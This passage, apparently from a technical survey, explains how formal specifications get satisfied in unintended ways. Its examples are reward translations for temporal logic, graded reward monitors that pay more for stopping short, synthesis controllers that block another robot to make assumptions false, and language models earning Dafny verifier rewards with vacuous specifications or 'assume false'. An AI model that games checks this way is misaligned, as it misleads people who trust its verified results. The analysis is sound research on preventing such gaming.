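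Hahn and colleagues illustrate the error by comparing two policies. The reliable policy always makes an accepting transition every tenth step. The risky policy has a 50% chance of entering a run where it makes one at every step, and otherwise it never makes any. If each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, the reliable policy averages 0.1 per step and the risky one averages 0.5. But the reliable policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, and the risky one with probability 0.5. The formula requires only that accepting transitions never stop, whereas the reward also depends on how often they occur.

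A penalty for failure would help only if the designer knew the odds of failure. If every step in the trap subtracts R points, a penalty above 0.8 makes the 50% gamble unattractive. A gamble that succeeds 99% of the time averages 0.99 − 0.01R, so the reliable policy scores higher only if R exceeds 89. The required penalty grows without limit as failures become rarer.

Both formulas are correct, so these loopholes lie between the written objective and the training signal.

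### A lottery in place of a count

Hahn and colleagues' repair changes both the automaton and the reward. It replaces Rabin pairs with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has two parts. The first part has no accepting transitions. At some point the automaton jumps to the second part, which is deterministic. The jump represents a guess about how the run will continue, for example that g0 will hold from now on. If the guess is wrong, the automaton doesn't accept the run.

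Engineers can make the guess an extra action for the agent to take. In the two-by-two grid, the robot can then base its guess on the marked cell it has landed on, so nobody has to choose between g0 and g1 in advance.

Hahn and colleagues add a final state that the agent can't leave, and give each accepting transition a small probability, 1 − ζ, of sending the agent there. The agent gets a reward only for reaching this state, so a policy's score is its probability of ever reaching it.

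With ζ = 0.99, each accepting transition has a 1% chance of winning. The reliable policy makes one every ten steps, so it needs about 1,000 steps on average to win, but it eventually wins with probability 1. The gambling policy wins with probability 1/2. The reliable policy now correctly ranks higher, because a policy that makes accepting transitions forever eventually wins, however slowly it makes them.

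But a policy can also earn the reward with finitely many accepting transitions, which creates a new loophole. Suppose policy A satisfies the formula with probability 0.6 and otherwise never makes an accepting transition. Policy B makes 100 accepting transitions and then reaches a dead end, so it never satisfies the formula. Each accepting transition has a 1 − ζ chance of earning the reward. With ζ = 0.99, policy B earns it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, so the agent prefers policy B. With ζ = 0.999, that probability falls to about 0.10, and the agent prefers policy A.

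Hahn and colleagues prove that a threshold for ζ always exists. ζ is large enough if (1 − ζ) · f < d, where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final pattern, and d is the difference in success probability between the best policy and the next best. In the example, f is 100 and d is 0.6, so any ζ above 0.994 works.

If some policy can succeed with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right ranking in theory. In practice, a low ζ can still lead to a bad policy. Hahn and colleagues built a model with one choice between two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in failure, and the other has none until it reaches lasting success. With 20 accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, a failing chain would score 0.999999, compared with 1 for the successful chain. After 20,000 training episodes, Q-learning assigned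 the two chains equal values when ζ was low, so the resulting policy succeeded half the time. At higher values of ζ, the policy chose correctly.

They also ran the method on 21 small models, including both counterexamples. The largest model had 122 states. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from full knowledge of the environment, confirmed the learned success probability in every case.

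### What no translation can do

To set ζ, a designer has to know something about the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent is supposed to discover. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues point out this dependence and find the same problem in a rival method with two discount factors. They report that practitioners simply pick a large value. They also ask which translations can exist if nobody knows the probabilities in advance.

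Discounted rewards can't translate every formula exactly, as Jothimurugan and colleagues' tutorial reported, and they fail even for the simplest goals. Suppose a robot can take a short route that reaches the goal at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot stranded. It can also take a slow route that always gets there in the end, with a 1% chance of arriving at each step. Under the formula "F goal" the slow route is better, 1 against 0.9. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the scores are:

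| Discount factor | Chance of arrival per step on the slow route | Short route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1% | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Raising the discount factor corrects the order, but a slower route can make it wrong again. Alur and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the reward depends on the whole history of the run, and that it also affects "always" formulas.

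Average rewards have no such bias towards early success. A reward machine that gives 1 at every step after the robot reaches the goal produces an average equal to the probability of reaching it. For "G safe", the machine gives 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. But Alur and colleagues prove that no average-reward machine works for "GF b" in every environment if its only input is the labels. If b recurs forever but very rarely, the run satisfies the formula, yet its average reward is almost the same as if b never held. Under any such machine, some policy with only a chance of frequent b therefore gets a higher average than one that guarantees rare b, as in Hahn and colleagues' example.

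Le and colleagues settled whether a reward machine that also takes the environment's states and actions as input can do better. They begin with the petrol station example, in which the car can wait at home or drive to the station and back. A car that visits once and then waits at home for the rest of the run has the same long-run average reward as a car that never leaves, because both averages equal the reward for waiting. No plain reward function can therefore distinguish the two, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A reward machine with states for "no visit", "one visit" and "more than one" can distinguish them by giving a reward of 1 per step only in "one visit".

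They then prove that a suitable average-reward machine exists for every LTL formula. The machine records every transition seen so far and uses this record to identify patterns of behaviour that would satisfy the formula if the agent repeated them forever. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows one of these patterns. If the agent deviates, the rewards stop and can resume only after the agent discovers a transition not yet on the record.

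The agent must keep to one pattern because a looser rule would leave a loophole. Suppose a robot can move freely between two rooms and must visit room 1 infinitely often. A machine that rewarded the robot whenever it could still succeed would also reward it for staying in room 2 forever.

A machine that stores all this becomes very large. With 20 possible transitions there are about a million different records, and each further transition doubles the number. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, a machine the size of the original automaton is enough. The larger, general machine would be hard for a person to inspect, although the formula it comes from may fit on one line.

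Le and colleagues also show that an agent can learn such objectives in the limit. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with the discount factor approaching 1 and the permitted error approaching 0. With probability 1, every policy after some point in the series is optimal, but nobody can calculate in advance where that point is.

Alur and colleagues had already proved that a firmer guarantee is impossible. Many algorithms for discounted rewards are "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerable error and chance of failure, and can then use the size of the problem alone to calculate how many samples the algorithm needs. No algorithm can offer this guarantee for "always" formulas. Suppose a plant has two buttons, and an operator has to press one at every step without ever causing a breakdown. One button is safe and the other causes a breakdown once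 in a million presses on average. After 10,000 presses of the faulty button, there is a 99% chance that nothing has gone wrong, but an operator who presses it forever will cause a breakdown with probability 1. However many tests a designer plans, there is a failure rate too low to detect.

Alur and colleagues also cite a result by Yang, Littman and Carbin that PAC learning is possible only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. These proofs concern the worst case. Alur and colleagues note that existing methods often work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning easier. Shao, for instance, presents an algorithm with a proof of optimality that needs fewer samples than earlier methods.

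### Discounted logic

Designers can regain the PAC guarantee by weakening the logic. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a version in which each temporal operator has a discount factor λ and a formula takes a value between 0 and 1:

- F p is worth λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- G p is worth 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never does.
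- "And" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher.

With λ = 0.99, an "always" rule that fails at step 500 still scores 0.993. This tolerance makes learning possible because the one-in-a-million button now scores almost as well as the safe one, so an agent that can't tell them apart loses little. In exchange, the designer gives up the strict meaning of "always".

The loss matters most when the formula combines safety with progress. Alur and colleagues consider the conjunction of F p and G q, whose value is the lower of its two parts' values. They observe that the best policy tries to keep q true only for the first log_λ 0.5 steps (69 steps for λ = 0.99), then tries to reach p as soon as possible.

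Suppose a robot has to reach a goal without ever leaving the path. The path takes 100 steps, and a shortcut across a flower bed takes ten. Keeping to the path is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If the robot crosses the flower bed at once, the safety part of the formula is worth almost nothing. The best policy is to wait on the path for 64 steps and then cross. The safety part is then worth 0.47 and the progress part 0.48, and the formula takes the lower of the two, 0.47. Ordinary LTL would give this run a value of 0.

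The discounts also have computational costs, as Alur and colleagues' comparison shows:

| Objective | Memory the best policy may need | Method for finding it when the probabilities are known | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward machine | Finite | Yes | Yes |
| LTL | Finite | Yes | Impossible |
| Discounted LTL, several discount factors | Infinite | Unknown | Yes |
| Discounted LTL, one discount factor | Finite | Yes | Yes |

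In the last case, a reward machine can reproduce the formula's value exactly.

Cutting every run off at a fixed length also makes PAC learning possible, but it makes some different goals equivalent. On a finite run, GF p and FG p both mean only that p holds at the last step. A patrol robot that should keep returning to a room could then satisfy its goal by being there only at the last step.

### Partial credit for an unfinished task

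Even a correctly translated formula may give an untrained agent no guidance, as in the storeroom example. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) addresses this with a logic for finite runs that grades how well a run satisfies a formula.

Basic facts take values between 0 and 1. In CartPole, for example, where a cart has to balance a pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 when it tilts about 12 degrees. "Not" subtracts a value from 1, "and" takes the minimum, and "or" takes the maximum. "Eventually" takes the highest value so far, and "always" takes the lowest so far.

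A program compiles the formula into a reward monitor, an automaton with numerical registers. After each step, the monitor updates the registers, and the agent's reward is the value of one of them, the reward register, multiplied by a weight. The monitor's size grows linearly with the formula's length. With several formulas, the agent receives the sum of the weighted rewards.

For CartPole, Adalat and Belardinelli give "always balanced" a weight of 4. If the pole tilts to 6 degrees, the register falls to 0.5 and the agent receives 2 per step instead of 4 for the rest of the episode. Further tilts of up to 6 degrees don't reduce the reward, because the register for "always" stores only the lowest value so far.

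Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded monitors with true-or-false ones and with each environment's original hand-written reward. They used 12 environments, including classic control problems, small grid worlds and three tests from DeepMind's collection of safety gridworlds. The measure was task completion, a score between 0 and 1 at the end of each episode, which the agents did not see. The averages below cover the whole of training, and the table shows half of the environments:

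| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

Graded monitors did better than true-or-false ones in 11 of the 12 environments, though often by only a point or two. The exception was Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that in such grids a measure of distance to the goal ignores obstacles, so partial credit can draw the agent into dead ends near the goal. The hand-written reward beat the graded monitor in nine environments.

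The largest gain was in Acrobot, where the task is to swing a two-link pendulum until its tip reaches a target height, but the two monitors differed in more than grading. The true-or-false monitor gave reaching the height a weight of 10, while the graded monitor gave it a weight of 50 and added a bonus for upward speed.

### Whether hovering pays more than finishing

At every step, the monitor gives the agent the current value of the formula as a reward, and the agent maximises the sum of these rewards. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the register always holds the correct value for the run so far. This doesn't guarantee that the sum ranks policies in the same order as the formula does.

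Acrobot shows how the two can differ. The graded monitor pays 50 times the greatest height so far and subtracts 1 per step to encourage speed. The episode ends when the tip reaches the target, which has a height of 1. Suppose the tip has already reached 0.9 and 100 steps remain. Because "eventually" keeps the maximum, the agent doesn't even have to hold the tip there. It can let the pendulum hang and collect 45 − 1 = 44 points per step. The table compares this with finishing at the next step, leaving out discounting and the speed bonus:

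| Payment rule | Stop at 0.9 | Finish at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 4,400 | 49 |
| As designed, but the episode continues after success | 4,400 | 4,900 |
| Time penalty of 50 per step instead of 1 | −500 | 0 |
| Payment only for increases in the register | −100 | 4 |

Under the rule as designed, stopping short earns about 90 times as much reward as finishing. Even an agent that stopped at 3% of the target height would collect 50 points, one more than for finishing at once. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the reward for stopping short from 4,400 points to about 2,790, still far more than 49. The speed bonus would widen the gap because it also accrues until the episode ends.

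Partial credit helped the agent learn, but it also made finishing the task earn less reward than stopping short. The true-or-false monitor doesn't have this loophole. It subtracts 1 point for each step the task is unfinished and gives 10 points for success. But agents trained on it completed only 4.8% of the task on average.

The agents trained with the graded monitor averaged 94.8%, so they didn't stop at 3%. It is harder to tell whether some stopped just below the target, because a graded score averages near misses together with successes. An optimal agent would exploit the loophole, but a learning algorithm may not find it, particularly if a pendulum that swings up to 0.9 usually continues past the target.

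Two of the alternatives in the table don't depend on whether the episode ends at the goal. A time penalty of 50 makes the reward negative on every step before the agent finishes, but in an environment where a crash ends the episode, it would give the agent a reason to crash early. Rewarding only increases in the greatest height reached avoids that problem. Apart from the small time penalty, the total reward is then 50 times that height, so finishing always gives more reward than stopping at 0.9.

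In Adalat and Belardinelli's design, if the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces all later rewards with a fixed value that is zero or negative. This safeguard has no effect on an agent that stops at 0.9, because that agent violates no safety formula.

If the fixed amount is zero, the safeguard can make a violation score higher than compliance. Suppose a self-driving car loses 1 point per step, gets 10 for arriving and needs 100 steps to get there. If it drives lawfully, it ends with −90. If it runs a red light at the first step, all its rewards and penalties become zero, and it ends with 0. A fixed amount of −2 per step would correct this as long as the episode continued after the violation. If running the light also ended the episode, the car would lose the 2 points only once, and the violation would again be the better choice.

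## A robot that meets its specification by blocking another robot

The graded monitors went wrong in converting a formula into rewards. Reactive synthesis uses no rewards or learning. A designer gives a solver a temporal-logic formula, and the solver either returns a controller, with a proof that all its runs satisfy the formula, or reports that no such controller exists. Even so, solvers have returned controllers that satisfy the formula in a way the designer would reject.

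### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis is a game between two players. The system is the controller the solver must build, and the environment is everything around it. At each step the environment chooses the inputs, such as the position of another vehicle, and the system responds with its outputs. The system wins a run if the run satisfies the formula. A specification is realisable if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does.

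Few useful specifications would be realisable if the environment could do anything. No robot can deliver a parcel through a door that someone holds shut forever. Designers therefore list assumptions A about the environment and guarantees G that the system must keep, and join them as "if A, then G". This formula is false only when A holds and G does not.

For full LTL, the cost of solving the game can grow doubly exponentially, as Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) note in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*. A cost of 2 to the power 2ⁿ already exceeds four billion at n = 5. Many tools therefore accept only a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give its core form:

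(GF p₁ and … and GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ and … and GF qₙ)

Each p and q is a combination of basic facts about a single step. If the environment makes every p true infinitely often, the system must make every q true infinitely often. Designers can add starting conditions and "always" rules about single moves. The solver works on whole sets of states at once, and the number of operations it needs grows only with the square of the number of states.

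### Two robots in a maze

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) uses a maze with three columns and two rows. The solver has to write a controller for one robot. A second robot, called the obstacle, is part of the environment.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | Robot's goal | Passage | Obstacle's goal |
| **Lower row** | Obstacle's goal and start | Passage | Robot's goal and start |

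Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the only way between the rows is through the middle. In each round, the obstacle moves by at most one cell, and then the robot does the same. Neither can enter an occupied cell.

The robot has to visit both of its goals infinitely often. It couldn't if the obstacle stopped in the passage for good, so the specification assumes that the obstacle also visits both of its own goals infinitely often, which requires it to keep leaving the passage.

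The designer has something like this in mind:

1. The robot waits in the lower right until the obstacle has moved to the upper row.
2. It moves to the lower middle cell and waits there until the obstacle reaches the upper right.
3. It goes up through the passage and left to its other goal.
4. It returns in the same way, letting the obstacle get down to the lower left first.

Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, and got a different controller. If the obstacle sets off through the passage, the robot waits until the obstacle has reached the upper row, then drives to the lower left cell, which is one of the obstacle's goals, and stays there forever. If the obstacle doesn't set off at once, the robot moves into the passage and stays there, trapping the obstacle in the lower left corner.

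In both cases the obstacle can no longer visit both of its goals, so the assumption is false. The robot doesn't visit its own goals again either, so the guarantee is also false. "If A, then G" is therefore true, and the solver's proof is valid.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

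### Why solvers find this solution

The solver works outwards from the goals and ranks each state by how soon the system can make progress, without favoring obstruction. A state counts as winning if, from there, the system can force a visit to its own goal or prevent the environment from ever reaching a goal it is assumed to reach. In a ten-state example, Majumdar and colleagues show that the standard algorithm can give a state of each kind the same rank, so a strategy built from the ranks can't distinguish between them.

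They write that such controllers are "not a theoretical curiosity" and that tools such as slugs regularly produce them. When they enlarged the maze, to as many as 20 rows or 63 columns, the standard algorithm returned a blocking controller every time. But these mazes are all variants of one problem in which blocking is easy.

Maoz and Ringert's *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* examines a broader sample of 79 specifications and finds that non-well-separation is a common problem. A specification is non-well-separated if the system can force the environment to violate the specification's assumptions. The analysis shows how many specifications have this loophole, but not how many finished controllers use it. Designers can run it before synthesis because it needs only the specification, and it identifies a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the fault.

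### Vacuity and how to detect it

The maze controller satisfies its specification vacuously, just as the storeroom robot that never used red satisfied "if red, then next blue". Engineers who verify hardware have long known this problem. For example, a chip that never produces a request passes the test "whenever there is a request, an acknowledgement eventually follows".

*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to Beer and colleagues, who in 2001 described how a formula can pass for the wrong reason and gave an efficient way to detect this. Kupferman and Vardi generalized the idea in 2003, saying that a formula holds vacuously if some part of it has no effect on whether the system passes. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) defines such a part as one that an engineer could replace with any other formula without making the system fail.

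An engineer needs to try only the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. In G(request → F acknowledgement), the engineer replaces "acknowledgement" with "false". Since "eventually false" can never hold, the formula now means "there is never a request". If the chip passes this version too, the original result was vacuous. *LASA* (2025), which uses a language model to draft properties for checking chip designs, states that the full test takes roughly as much work as one ordinary check for each part of the formula. A model checker can also look for an "interesting witness", a run that satisfies the formula and makes every part of it matter, such as one where a request occurs and is acknowledged.

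*Bounded Loops* reports that commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuity, but finds no equivalent in the software that runs AI agents, where a hand-written test often decides whether the agent has finished its task.

The same replacement reveals the fault in the controller from slugs. With "false" in place of the guarantees, the specification becomes "the obstacle does not keep its assumptions", and every run of that controller satisfies it. But a small change to the controller would hide the fault. Suppose the robot follows the intended strategy if the obstacle moves in the first round, and otherwise parks in the passage forever. In some runs both robots reach all their goals, so those runs violate the changed specification and the test reports no vacuity. The robot still blocks the obstacle permanently if the obstacle does not move in the first round.

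Vacuity tests have other practical limits. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues observe that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check, and that users don't consider every reported vacuity a problem. Most tests also need a finished system to examine. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* addresses the harder case in which only a specification exists, as at the start of synthesis.

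### Keeping the obstacle's goals within reach

Closing the loophole by requiring "A and G" instead of "if A, then G" makes the specification unrealisable, because the obstacle can stand still and no controller can make it move. The solver therefore returns nothing.

Majumdar and colleagues keep the original specification and add a second requirement, which they call non-conflictingness. At every point in every run, the environment must still have some way to continue that meets its assumptions. The robot must never make it impossible for the obstacle to reach its goals, though it doesn't have to make the obstacle reach them. If the obstacle visits its goals whenever it can, both the assumptions and the guarantees hold.

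Both moves by slugs break this rule because once the robot has parked permanently in the lower left cell or in the passage, the obstacle can no longer satisfy the assumption. Under the intended strategy, the robot also stands in the passage for a time, but the obstacle can still go on to the upper right, and the robot then moves out of the way.

No LTL formula can express the new requirement, because it is not a property of single runs. Suppose two controllers both send the robot to the lower left cell once the obstacle has gone up. One keeps it there forever. The other moves it away as soon as the obstacle reaches the upper right, and then follows the intended strategy. If the obstacle stops permanently in the upper middle cell, both controllers produce the same run, in which the robot stays in the lower left forever. The obstacle could have freed its goal by moving one cell to the right,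 but only under the second controller. An LTL formula that rejected this run would reject both controllers.

Majumdar and colleagues use two small graphs to prove that no test of runs one at a time can define non-conflictingness. LTL is such a test. It accepts a controller if each of its runs passes, so removing runs can never turn a pass into a fail. In the first graph, the environment can reach its goal from every state. The second graph keeps only one of the runs, which circles forever through three states outside the goal, so the environment can no longer reach it. Removing runs has therefore broken non-conflictingness.

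The requirement belongs to branching-time logic, which describes the possible continuations at each point as well as the one that occurs. CTL\*, a logic of this kind, adds the operators A, "on every continuation", and E, "on some continuation". For a single assumed goal p, the requirement is AG EF p, which means that at every point of every run, some continuation reaches p. The more expressive formalism closes a loophole that a more careful LTL specification could not close. The designer doesn't have to write the extra formula, because the new solver imposes the requirement on any GR(1) specification.

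### What the repair costs

The standard GR(1) algorithm finds the winning states with three nested loops, each of which adds or removes states until nothing changes. It counts a state as winning if the system can keep the environment away from the environment's goal. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth loop, so that such a state counts only if some move from it also leads closer to the system's own goal.

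A system might still visit all its own goals over and over while one of the environment's goals is never reached. Majumdar and colleagues give a test for this possibility. Where it exists, they add the environment's neglected goals to the system's list. The system must then ensure that those goals are visited too, as long as the environment satisfies its assumptions.

The extra loop doesn't change the order of growth. The number of operations on sets of states is still at most proportional to the square of the number of states, multiplied by the number of system goals and the number of environment goals. The measured times and the sizes of the controllers did grow:

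| Maze (columns × rows) | Goals per robot | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

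Every controller in the third column blocks the obstacle, which largely explains why those controllers are so small. To check this, Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so the robot could no longer make the assumption false. For the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm's controller then had 3,926 states instead of 64, and the new algorithm's had 6,000. The standard algorithm was still faster, taking 37 seconds compared with 163. On three benchmarks without "infinitely often" assumptions, the two algorithms returned the same controllers in almost the same time.

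They also tried a shortcut that considers fewer combinations of goals. It found no controller in the two wider mazes, and in the 3 × 20 maze it took 337 seconds, longer than the full method.

The repair depends on the model of the environment. Non-conflictingness requires only that the obstacle can still reach its goals under the map and the rules of movement. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, the obstacle has reached the upper middle cell but needs to recharge in the lower left before going on, and the robot is waiting in the lower middle cell, blocking the way back. The controller meets the requirement because the obstacle can still move right on the map, but the real obstacle can't go on without recharging, so the two robots wait forever. The designer could add the battery to the model, but would first have to know that it mattered.

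### Other ways to treat assumptions

Forcing the environment to fail is only one way in which a system can misuse an "if A, then G" specification. Bloem and colleagues propose four aims for a good controller:

- "Be Correct": keep the guarantees if the environment keeps its assumptions.
- "Don't be Lazy": keep them as well as possible even if it doesn't.
- "Never Give Up": if success is not certain, still try for it.
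- "Cooperate": allow or help the environment to keep its assumptions.

Standard synthesis meets only the first aim. Suppose an air-traffic control system has to work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, that assumption is false, and the system may serve none of them.

Bloem and colleagues show the difference by scoring the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the scores within a column matters:

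| Assumptions | Guarantees | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Broken | Kept | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Kept | Broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Broken | Broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The parked robot produces the outcome in the last row, which gets the highest score under the standard scheme and the lowest under the cooperative one. The error-resilient scheme ranks it below a robot that does its job but above one that tries and fails while the obstacle behaves as assumed.

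GR(1) tools already include a partial remedy. They use a stricter reading of the specification, under which the system must obey its own "always" rules for as long as the environment obeys its "always" rules. Suppose a server has to grant every request at the next step, and the specification assumes that the client makes requests infinitely often but never repeats one before getting a grant. If the server never grants anything, the client has to break one of these assumptions after its first request, either by repeating the request or by never making another. Under the stricter reading, this does not excuse the server, which violates the specification as soon as it fails to grant the first request. But if the designer changes "at the next step" to "eventually", the server never breaks its rule at any particular moment, so it can again refuse forever. All the goals in the maze are of this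 open-ended kind, so the stricter reading didn't stop the robot from parking.

The survey covers several more thorough approaches:

| Approach | What the solver does | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust synthesis | Allows only small failures by the system after small failures by the environment | Plans only for the worst case, so the system may do less than it could in a friendlier environment |
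| Best-effort strategies | Where it can't ensure success, picks a strategy that no other strategy beats in every respect | Does not reward cooperation |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Builds both components, each of which must work with any version of the other that meets its own specification | May find no solution even where two particular components would work together |
| Rational synthesis | Proposes a strategy for every component, such that none has a reason to deviate | The system may fail if another component behaves differently, even within its specification |

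Bloem and colleagues concluded that none of the approaches meets all four aims. The later non-conflicting algorithm does not either. It meets the correctness aim and part of the cooperation aim, but if the obstacle breaks down by itself, the robot is still not required to visit its goals.

They also describe a condition on the specification, under which the environment must be able to keep its assumptions whatever the system does. A solver can test this by swapping the two players' roles. If the condition holds, no controller can block the environment, but Bloem and colleagues consider it rather strong, and it would rule out the original maze. Later methods accept specifications that fail this condition and restrict the controller instead. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) build "kind" controllers that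 never prevent the environment from satisfying any assumption.

### Assumptions chosen to make a problem solvable

All these methods take the assumptions as given, but designers often add assumptions because the solver has found a specification unrealisable. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) automated this process in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*. When synthesis fails, their program examines a strategy by which the environment defeats every controller, proposes assumptions that would forbid it, and repeats this until the specification becomes realisable. It discards any assumption that contradicts the existing ones, because every controller satisfies "if false, then G". A consistent assumption can still be false in the real world, and Alur and colleagues leave the user to judge whether a proposal fits the design.

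Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions mainly to make a controller possible, rather than to describe the environment in which it will work. Their example is an arbiter that gives two devices access to a shared bus, a channel for data on a chip. It must eventually grant every request, never serve both devices at once, and grant nothing while a third party has locked the bus. The arbiter could never serve either device if the lock stayed on, so the specification includes the assumption that the bus is never locked. A single lock makes this assumption false, and the specification then places no further requirements on the arbiter, even after the lock comes off.

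An earlier automatic repair dropped the assumption, but to keep the specification realisable it also dropped the rule against granting access while the bus is locked, so the resulting controller could ignore the lock. Georgescu and colleagues point out that two weaker assumptions would have preserved all the guarantees. One is that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, and the other is that it is never locked while a device has access.

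The second assumption could bring back the loophole from the maze. In a game where the arbiter moves after seeing the lock, the arbiter could make this assumption false by granting access to a locked bus, and it would then no longer have to meet any of its guarantees. The first assumption doesn't have this weakness, because the arbiter has no control over the lock.

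## Language models rewarded for verified program specifications

Researchers now use program verifiers to reward language models. A verifier proves that a program meets its specification for every possible input, so a model can't pass by handling only the cases in a test. But the proof can be valid even when the specification is faulty. Models have earned the reward with specifications that any program would meet, and with programs that always return zero.

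### What a program verifier checks

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write a specification next to the code, as in this method for finding the larger of two whole numbers:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  requires true
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{ m := if a >= b then a else b; }
```

A "requires" line is a precondition, which anyone calling the method must meet. Here it is "true", so every input is allowed. An "ensures" line is a postcondition, which must hold when the method finishes. Here the result must be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. Dafny turns the code and the specification into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. Longer programs need hints for the solver, such as loop invariants, which are facts that hold on every pass through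 a loop.

Programmers can also write "assume" in the code, which makes the verifier accept a fact without proof. This is useful while a proof is unfinished.

Suppose a programmer replaces the last line with one that always returns 0. The verifier rejects the method, but any of three changes would make it pass:

| Change | Why the method passes | What a caller can conclude about the result |
|---|---|---|
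| Replace both postconditions with "ensures true" | "True" holds after any code | Nothing |
| Replace "requires true" with "requires false" | No input meets the precondition, so there is nothing to prove | Nothing, because no caller can meet the precondition |
| Add "assume false" to the code | Anything follows from a contradiction | That it is the larger number, which is wrong |

The last column matters because Dafny checks callers against a method's specification, not its code. The first two changes are vacuous and make the method useless to callers. The third is worse, because proofs about callers can then rely on a false claim.

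None of the three relies on an error in the verifier. They suggest that, in general, if a verifier is sound, meaning it never accepts a false proof, no one can get credit for a given statement without proving it, so the remaining loopholes are in the choice of statement. Experiments with language models test this claim.

### Rewarding specifications for what they exclude

In *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a finished Dafny program without annotations and has to add preconditions, postconditions and hints. The model therefore chooses what the verifier checks. If the reward depended only on the verifier, the model could earn full reward by writing "ensures true", a postcondition that always holds. *Re:Form* (2025) had already reported that a model trained on Dafny exploited the verification reward by writing weak specifications. The paper addressed this by checking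 whether the model's specification logically implied a reference specification.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two properties. A specification is sound if it allows everything the program can do, and complete if it allows nothing else. The verifier checks only soundness. To estimate completeness, they built tests of the specification, which they call spectests, in four steps:

1. A language model proposes inputs.
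2. The program runs on them, which gives the true outputs.
3. The language model proposes wrong outputs for the same inputs.
4. Each candidate specification either rejects or allows each wrong pair.

One of their examples is a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A weak specification has the precondition that the array is non-empty, and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. A stronger one drops the precondition and also requires the result to be one of the elements if the array is non-empty.

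| Input | True output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Allows | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Allows | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | Allows | Allows |

Both specifications allow the last pair, the weak one because an empty array fails its precondition, and the stronger one because its conditions apply only to the elements, and there are none.

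The reward has four parts, and a candidate that fails one stage gets nothing for later stages:

- 0.05 if the output contains readable Dafny code
- 0.15 if it compiles
- 0.30 if it passes verification
- up to 0.50 for the share of spectests it rejects

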